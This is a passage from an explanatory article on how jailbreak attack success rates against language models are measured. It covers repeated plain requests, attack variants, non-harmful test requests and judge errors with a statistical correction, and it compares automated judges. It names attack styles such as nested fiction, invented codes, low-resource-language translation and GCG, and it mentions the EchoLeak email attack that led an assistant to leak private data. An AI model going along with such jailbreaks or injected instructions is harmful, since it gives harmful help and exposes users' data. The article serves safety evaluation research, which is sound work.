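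The success rate over 49 tries can rise while the rate for one try stays the same. Suppose that 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20 percent for one try and also for 49. If instead every request succeeds 20 percent of the time, the rate for one try is still 20 percent, but nearly every request succeeds at least once in 49 tries. More random settings moved the model from something like the first case toward the second. For the same reason, putting an average success rate into the formula won't reliably give the right answer for a set of requests that differ in difficulty.

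Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, and compared them with a baseline of asking once in plain form. On the smaller Llama 2 chat model, the best method had a success rate of 88 percent, and most of the others stayed below 60 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, under more random settings, and got at least one success on 83 percent of them. The two studies used different judges to score success, so Chouldechova and colleagues don't treat the figures as directly comparable, but they conclude that new attacks should have to beat repeated plain requests.

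Changing the number of answers each attack is allowed can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack based on nested fiction with one that keeps rewording the request. When fiction was allowed one answer and rewording up to 25, rewording had a success rate of 64 percent and fiction 32 percent. When each was allowed up to five, fiction had a success rate of 66 percent and rewording 16 percent. The second test also gave rewording one starting point instead of five, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

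The same problem arises when an attack has many versions. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 versions of an attack that uses an invented code, all on one model and the same 100 requests. Three reasonable ways of counting gave very different results:

- The best version succeeded on 81 percent of the requests.
- The average over all versions was about 16 percent.
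- At least one version succeeded on every request.

The best version's success rate matters if an attacker will find that version and use it for everything. The rate at which any version succeeds matters if the attacker can try all 36. The average is harder to interpret because it depends on how many weak versions the researchers included. Papers often don't make clear which figure they report. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for the best single attack and another used it for any success among many.

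Comparisons between categories of attack are just as easily distorted. If testers try each request with ten versions of role play and two of encoding, and count a category as successful when any of its versions works, role play gets five times as many chances. The model could then look weak against role play because of how the testers counted.

### Requests that aren't harmful

A test can also include requests that models have no good reason to refuse. For the study that became the JailbreakRadar benchmark, Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate companies' usage policies. Between 31 and 52 percent succeeded without any attack, depending on the model, and the figure reached 94 percent in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that no reasonable policy would forbid, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully, so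 the high rates don't necessarily show that the models were very unsafe.

They looked most closely at the ten requests about political activities, a category in which Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared each request with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with the request would clearly break the policy in only one case. Seven requests were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

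Many of the requests were questions about whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign material, and didn't name a candidate, an audience or an issue. A model that answers yes and asks for details hasn't produced any campaign material. The policy also prohibited "facilitating" political campaigning, and several borderline verdicts depend on how broadly you read that word. Other readers might well count more than one clear violation, but the high success rate would still be weak evidence that the models broke the policy.

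Test requests can also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that some JailbreakBench requests succeed without an attack even on newer models, and suggests that updated policies may no longer forbid them. Subtracting the success rate without an attack, as MLCommons does, only partly solves this problem. A harmless request that a model answers with or without an attack adds nothing to the difference, so every attack looks weaker than it would on a set without such requests.

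Success rates for different hazards are also hard to compare because testers rarely check whether, for example, their requests about hate are as hard to get answered as their requests about adult content. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. The comparison would make sense if the requests were a sample of what people ask, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure occurs in use. Attack categories are easier to compare because testers can apply each attack to the same requests.

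### How a judge's errors change the rate

Even with the right requests and the same number of tries, the reported rate depends on the judge. Let *a* be the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. For one answer per request, the rate that testers should expect to report is

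expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly judges 80 percent of the answers from each. But it makes different mistakes on the two systems, perhaps because they write differently. Their figures imply the following counts for 1,000 answers from each system.

| | System A | System B |
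|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge recognizes | 380 | 450 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 80 | 150 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

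In practice, judges do treat systems differently. In reported tests of one attack, the judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In the same work, two judges ranked a pair of newer Claude models in opposite orders. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 percent.

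The formula also applies to categories of attack. Suppose a judge recognizes 90 percent of successful role-playing attacks but only 40 percent of successful encoded ones, because it has trouble reading the answers. Suppose it also wrongly counts 5 percent of failed attacks in both categories as successes. If the true success rates are 20 percent for role play and 40 percent for encoding, the testers will report about 22 and 19 percent. They would conclude that role play is slightly more dangerous, even though encoding works twice as often.

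Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme case of disagreement between judges. They translated requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu, and translated the answers back into English. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 96 percent of 150 cases as successes. A second judge, a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 2.7 percent. Translation ranked first among eight attacks under the first judge and last under the second. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request.

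### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If testers know how often the judge errs, they can solve the formula for the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the result, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*a* = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and system B also gives 0.5. Testers must estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of answers that people have labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore combines the correction with a confidence interval and a way to choose the sample that makes the interval narrower.

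The correction works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a judge flags 60 percent of successful attacks and 50 percent of failed ones, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of two percentage points in the reported rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

The labeled sample must also resemble the answers in the test. The sample used to check MLCommons's version 1.0 judge did not, and putting the judge's error rates from that sample into the formula gives a true rate of about minus 42 percent, which is impossible. Testers who want to compare categories need enough human labels in each one to estimate its error rates separately.

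### More tries also mean more mistakes

Repeated tries give the judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, then after 50 tries per request it will have flagged at least one answer for 39.5 percent of requests, even if no answer is harmful.

This casts some doubt on the 83 percent that Chouldechova and colleagues got by asking repeatedly. They used Huang and colleagues' classifier as the judge and didn't report checking the answers by hand. In a similar experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests 100 times each to the same small Llama 2 chat model. The phrase-matching judge counted at least one success for every request, Huang and colleagues' classifier for 80 percent of requests, and the stricter language model for 50 percent. One of the researchers read the answers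 informally and put the figure at about 42 percent. The requests and settings differed, so these results can't be used to correct the 83 percent. But repeated asking is probably a weaker attack than that figure suggests, though still much stronger than a single request.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides much more evidence from human labels. The researchers ran several attacks on four models and had people label 6,642 of the answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22 percent (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). The judge's false alarms inflated the results most for an attack that can try up to 10,000 times per request.

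The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the subject. They were therefore unreliable on the answers that decide an attack's success rate. Their accuracy across all answers may be higher, because the collection left out everything the first judge had considered safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to recognize.

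### Better ways to judge an answer

*JailMeter* tries to improve on asking a language model for a single verdict. It first removes material that could mislead the judge, such as the story or computer code an attack has wrapped around the answer. One language model splits the answer into short pieces, and another selects those relevant to the original request. Two more score the selection for relevance and brevity, and the process repeats until the score stops improving. A final model reads only the selected pieces and decides whether they fully answer the request.

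The researchers tested JailMeter on 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, after excluding obvious refusals. People had labeled 73 of the answers as successful jailbreaks. JailMeter agreed with the human label on all but nine answers (97.27 percent agreement). The table compares it with other methods on the same data. Recall is the TPR, and precision is the share of flagged answers that were real successes. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the success rate that testers using each method would have reported.

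| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | | | | 22% |
| JailMeter | 97.27% | 93.24% | 94.52% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT's scoring rules | 80.89% | 69.23% | 25.71% | 8% |
| HarmBench's prompt for a judge | 79.70% | 52.68% | 80.82% | 34% |
| Refusal phrases plus a safety filter | 77.88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JailbreakRadar's criteria | 29.09% | 23.61% | 98.63% | 92% |

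The method that combined refusal phrases with a safety filter found no jailbreaks, but it still classified 78 percent of the answers correctly because 78 percent were failed jailbreaks. StrongREJECT's rules and HarmBench's prompt had almost the same accuracy, but one would have given a success rate four times as high as the other.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. JailMeter counts only complete answers, as did the people who labeled the data. JailbreakRadar also counts incomplete or fictional help, so some of its apparent errors come from its broader definition. That definition might suit a company that wants no help given at all, while the narrower one might be better for estimating how useful an attack is to a criminal.

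JailMeter's result also comes from its developers' own dataset. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judging methods on those 330 answers and on 400 from another collection, using the same language model for the five methods that need one. JADES did best on both, with accuracies of 95.2 and 92.3 percent. It breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, weights them, and scores how well the answer deals with each.

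StrongREJECT's rules reached 93.0 percent accuracy on the 330 answers in Mu's test, compared with 80.89 percent in the earlier test. The main known difference is the language model that applied the rules. A judge's published accuracy may therefore not hold if someone keeps the method but replaces the model.

The choice of judge model can matter even more when the judge also guides the attack. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran an improved version of GCG with three language models as judges, and the reported success rate ranged from 6 to 88 percent. Because each judge also guided the search, part of that range may reflect real differences in the attacks.

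Davis and colleagues propose a more cautious method. A language model is given only the answer and tries to reconstruct the request. A second model writes five decoys that resemble the original request but ask for something different. In each of five comparisons, a judge decides whether the reconstruction, a decoy or neither matches the original. The answer counts as a success only if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. With this method, the range of success rates for the same attack narrowed to between 36 and 48 percent.

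The method almost never mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real successes. In one test, it failed to recover the request from about 40 percent of the answers that had substantially fulfilled it, with a range of 27 to 51 percent depending on the model. A judge this cautious protects against exaggerated claims about an attack, but it could also make a system look safer than it is. Its caution doesn't make success rates easier to compare if it misses more successes in one category than in another.

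### Findings that need no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their argument to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. Much red teaming is meant to show that a failure can happen, or to discover unforeseen kinds of failure. To show that an email could make the assistant leak private data, the researchers who found EchoLeak didn't need to know how often the attack worked. The strategies in the interview study are also worth knowing, even though nobody measured their success rates.

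Even a single example has to be checked, because a chatbot may have invented the hidden instructions that an attacker seems to have extracted. But one confirmed case shows that a system can fail in a particular way, and a developer can start work on a defense before anyone has measured a success rate.
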